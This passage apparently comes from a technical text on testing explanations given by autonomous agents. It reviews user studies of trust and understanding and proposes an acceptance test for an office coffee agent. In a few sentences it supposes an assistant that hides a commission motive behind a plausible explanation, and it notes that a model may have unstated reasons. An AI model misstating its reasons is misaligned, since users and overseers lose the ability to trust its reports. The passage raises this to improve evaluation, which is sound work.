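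Explanations from opaque agents are harder to test because nobody can write the agents' reasons into the program. Researchers can still plant a reason in the input, as Chen, Benton and colleagues did with their hints, and check whether the explanation mentions it. This tests for only one reason, and the model may have had others that the tester doesn't know about.

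## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can be true but useless to the person who asked for it. When the robot vacuum cleaner reports that it stopped because of an obstacle and an obscured sensor, a service engineer knows what to do next, but the owner may not know where the sensor is or that wiping it would solve the problem.

Schwammberger calls the missing property explanation goodness. She defines an explanation as good if it stems from a correct explanation and measurably helps a particular group of recipients understand the explanandum. A false explanation therefore can't be good, even if people like it and find it reassuring.

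Schwammberger also defines good explanations more loosely, as ones that increase understanding or trust. The stricter definition is better for testing, because an explanation that reveals a fault should reduce trust. She concludes that measuring how good an explanation is requires user studies, and cites a literature review that found too little empirical evidence from such studies.

### What to measure

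Testers can measure the effect of an explanation in several ways. The table applies them to the coffee agent.

| Measure | What the tester asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How good was this explanation?" | A false answer can score as well as a true one |
| Reported understanding | "Do you understand why it went to the kitchen?" | People can feel they understand when they don't |
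| Prediction | "Where would it go if Ann were in?" | Some people would guess correctly without an explanation |
| Task performance | "Find out why this order was late" | The result also depends on skill and experience |
| Calibrated trust | "Would you accept this decision or overrule it?" | The tester has to know which decisions are wrong |

Satisfaction is the weakest evidence that explanations help people, because people can be satisfied without having learned anything. A high satisfaction score does show that people are willing to read the explanations, which matters if they would otherwise ignore them.

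Asking people to predict what the agent will do is a better test of understanding, as long as the question describes a new situation. If the agent has just explained that it went to the kitchen because Ann was out, asking people where it goes when Ann is out tests only their memory.

To measure calibrated trust, the tester has to include some wrong decisions and compare how often people accept each kind:

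```
gap = share of right decisions accepted − share of wrong decisions accepted
```

Suppose a tester shows people equal numbers of right and wrong decisions and gets these illustrative results:

| Version | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Explanation A | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Explanation B | 75% | 20% | 55 points |

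Explanation A raises overall acceptance but doesn't help people tell right decisions from wrong ones. Explanation B does help them, even though it lowers overall acceptance from 55% to 47.5%. If the tester asked people only "do you trust this agent?", A would probably rank first and B last. The tester can also ask people how often they think the agent is right, then compare their estimates with its actual record.

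### Which reasons people prefer

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested whether people like explanations made of beliefs, desires and valuings, the factors that Winikoff and colleagues' method produces. Participants read about SAM, an imaginary phone assistant that buys them a bus ticket although they usually walk or cycle home. They then rated and ranked five explanations.

One explanation included all five factors: no bicycle was available, money was available, the bus was quickest, SAM needed a ticket to let the user take the bus, and SAM wanted the user to be able to take it. The other four explanations left some out. Participants liked the combination of beliefs and valuings best. The full version and the explanation with only a valuing came next, and the two without valuings came last.

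The odds that participants would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included a valuing, about 2.3 times as high when it included beliefs, and about 1.7 times as high when it included desires. Links to later actions, such as needing the ticket to take the bus, cut the odds by more than two-thirds. However, the only explanation with a link was also the longest, so participants may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't recommend removing links yet.

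These results are good evidence that an agent should mention its preferences, but they come from a single written scenario. They also can't show whether people would notice if an agent misstated its preferences. If SAM had really chosen the bus because the bus company paid a commission, participants would have had no reason to rate the same explanation lower.

The trust question was also leading. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that they trusted SAM *because* it could give a relevant explanation. Their answers correlated moderately with their general trust in technology (0.46, from 74 people), which suggests that testers should measure general trust before showing anyone an explanation.

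### Full, contrastive or no explanation

Winikoff's 2026 study is more informative because it included a group that received no explanation. He recruited adults through Prolific, an online platform, and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Each participant read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, or about 35 per group.

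| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference: contrastive or full | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Trust: contrastive against full | Contrastive higher for the robot (median 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5) and the drone (3.67 against 3.17) |
| Reported understanding: contrastive against full | Contrastive higher in one scenario out of six |
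| Belief that the system acted correctly: contrastive against full | Contrastive higher in two scenarios out of six |
| Trust: either kind against none | No significant difference |
| Belief that the system acted correctly: full against none | Full *lower* in two scenarios out of six |

The last two rows are the most important for engineers. Winikoff expected both kinds of explanation to increase trust, but he found no clear benefit from explaining. The median trust score was higher without an explanation than with a full one, though the difference was not statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

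In two scenarios, participants preferred full explanations, but those who read them were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than those who read no explanation. Choosing explanations by preference in these scenarios would therefore have meant choosing the ones that made people doubt a system Winikoff describes as trustworthy. He suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

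The evidence that contrastive explanations work better than full ones is weaker than the individual p-values suggest. Winikoff tested reported understanding separately in six scenarios, and one gave a p-value of 0.041. If there were no real effect and the six tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below 0.05 about 26% of the time. The trust result for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) is more convincing than the one for the drone (p = 0.042).

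He also excluded 27 people whose answers to the short and long trust questions didn't match. This removed careless answers, but it could have biased the result if one type of explanation made people less consistent. Participants didn't have to predict what the robot or drone would do next, so the study measured perceived rather than actual understanding.

Winikoff cites other studies with similarly mixed results. Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car didn't improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss. A tester who measured only understanding would have missed this benefit.

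### Explanations of a self-driving car

CEMA explains a self-driving car's decisions by simulating how the scene could have gone differently. To find out whether people value its explanations, Gyevnar and colleagues compared them with ones written by people. They first asked 54 participants to watch short animated videos of driving scenarios and explain what the car did. From the usable explanations, they selected 25 of the best for each of four scenarios.

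Another 200 people then rated a mixture of these human explanations and CEMA's on a 5-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which was not a significant difference. When the survey didn't reveal which explanations came from CEMA, the human ones scored 0.22 points lower, which was significant. CEMA's explanations therefore did at least as well as carefully selected ones from members of the public rather than driving experts.

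Half of the participants answered nine questions about trust before they saw any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. The biggest difference was in agreement that self-driving cars make predictable decisions, which averaged 3.33 in the second group and 3.10 in the first. Agreement that people can count on the cars to be correct at all times was almost the same, at 2.32 and 2.30.

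The effect is small, and it isn't clear that CEMA caused it. The second group had also read human explanations and had apparently watched videos of the car driving well, which the first group had not yet seen. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations higher trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have given higher ratings because they already trusted such cars. The questions were also about self-driving cars in general, so the answers don't show whether participants trusted this car to the right extent.

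A comparison group that watched the same videos without explanations would have separated two of these effects. Asking participants where the car would go if the vehicle ahead sped up would have shown whether they could predict the car's decisions.

### Trust in a system that is wrong

The studies of the pancake robot, the drone and the self-driving car were not designed to distinguish a helpful explanation from one that makes people accept every decision. The system's decisions were sensible in all three, so higher trust looked like success. The same increase in trust would have been dangerous if the car had misjudged a gap in the traffic.

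In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied people who made decisions, such as whether a review was positive, with advice from an AI system. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and their decisions were no better than those made with the advice alone. The study didn't involve robots, but someone who supervises a robot faces a similar choice between accepting a decision and overruling it.

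Gyevnar (2024) acknowledges in *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* that CEMA does not yet sufficiently address trust calibration. He suggests that a future version could ask users about their trust during a conversation and adjust its explanations accordingly.

Explanations can also cause people to trust a system too little. Winikoff reports that Kaptein and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to follow their system's recommendations. They speculated that this was because the system had told people things they already knew. If the recommendations were sound, the explanations did harm even if they were all true.

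### What the studies leave open

Reading about a robot is very different from supervising one. Participants who read a written scenario know what the situation is and can take as long as they like to consider it, whereas a rover operator may see only a blurred camera image and have a few seconds to decide whether to take over. Participants' answers also have no consequences, so someone who reports high trust in a rescue drone might still take control of it in a real search.

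Written scenarios are inexpensive and show every participant the same case, so they are useful for discarding bad wording early. Before deployment, engineers should test the remaining explanations on a working system or a realistic simulator, and record what people do as well as what they report.

The participants were mostly members of the public or students. In Winikoff's study, for example, 38 of the 104 had no programming experience. The participants' ratings are relevant to a domestic robot, but an accident investigator may need the long explanation that they found off-putting. A better test for investigators would be to give them an explanation of a simulated accident with a known cause and count how many identify that cause.

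Few investigators or certifiers will be available, so a tester will want to give each of them several cases. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, which makes them less informative than the same number of answers from different people. A standard correction for *m* cases per person is:

```
effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)
```

Here *r* measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If 8 investigators each judge 10 cases and *r* is 0.3, their 80 answers give about as much information as 22 independent ones, so adding investigators helps more than adding cases.

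Most studies also show people a finished explanation, but real users can ask follow-up questions. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) comes closer to a conversation. Its 89 participants each read five transcripts in which a person asks a shopping robot questions such as why it bought the glasses and why it didn't buy everything. The study compared the researchers' method with two simpler ones. One left out which alternatives the robot had considered, and the other kept the content but translated the robot's logical formulas directly into stock sentences. This design can show whether a problem lies in an explanation's content or its wording.

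But the participants still read somebody else's questions. To test a dialogue properly, testers need to let people ask their own questions, then measure how many they ask and how long they take to reach a correct understanding. A short contrastive answer might do better in such a test, because people can ask for any missing details they need. It might also do worse if they stop after the first answer and wrongly assume it was complete.

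### An acceptance test for the coffee agent

The coffee agent's contract already includes a prediction test with a pass mark of 16 out of 20 staff, but 20 people are too few for a reliable result. The table shows the agent's chance of passing, depending on how many people in the whole workforce would predict correctly. It also covers a test with 40 people and a slightly lower pass mark.

| Share of all staff who would predict correctly | Chance of at least 16 out of 20 | Chance of at least 30 out of 40 |
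|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 5% | 4% |
| 70% | 24% | 31% |
| 80% | 63% | 84% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

If the customer accepts an agent whose answers 80% of staff understand, the original test would wrongly reject such an agent 37% of the time. The larger test reduces this to 16% and is as likely as the original to reject an agent whose answers only 60% of staff understand.

Neither test shows that the explanations made the difference, because some staff might predict correctly just from knowing their office. The tester therefore needs a second group that sees what the agent did but not its explanations. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

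```
n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the expected shares of correct predictions with and without explanations. The factor 7.85 gives the test a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it exists. If a small pilot suggests 80% with explanations and 55% without, then *n* = 7.85 × 0.4075 / 0.0625 ≈ 51.2, so the tester needs 52 people per group, or 104 in total. Winikoff collected 161 responses and kept 104, so an online test should allow for similar losses.

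The test should also include a wrong decision. For example, a member of staff orders free coffee, but the agent buys coffee from the shop and truthfully explains that the shop has the best coffee. Staff should reject this decision despite the explanation. The revised contract could then have three conditions, with illustrative thresholds that the customer and supplier agree before they see any results:

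| Condition | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions with explanations | At least 39 of 52 (75%) |
| Improvement over the group without explanations | The 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero |
| Acceptance of the wrong decision | No more than 10 percentage points higher with explanations than without |

Suppose 42 of 52 people predict correctly with explanations and 29 of 52 without. The agent meets the first condition. The improvement is 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 42 points, so the agent also meets the second. A customer who wanted to be confident of at least a 10-point improvement would need a larger test.

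The third condition is only a rough check at this sample size. If explanations had no effect and about 30% of each group accepted the wrong decision, the condition would still fail by chance about one time in eight. Ruling out a 10-point increase with reasonable confidence would take about 260 people per group.

Now suppose 14 people accept the wrong decision without an explanation and 27 accept it with one. This increase of 25 points is far above the limit, so the agent fails, even though its answers were true and helped people predict what it would do. The engineers could change the answer to "You asked for free coffee, but I bought coffee from the shop because it is the best". They should then repeat the test with new participants, because the original participants already know the decision was wrong.
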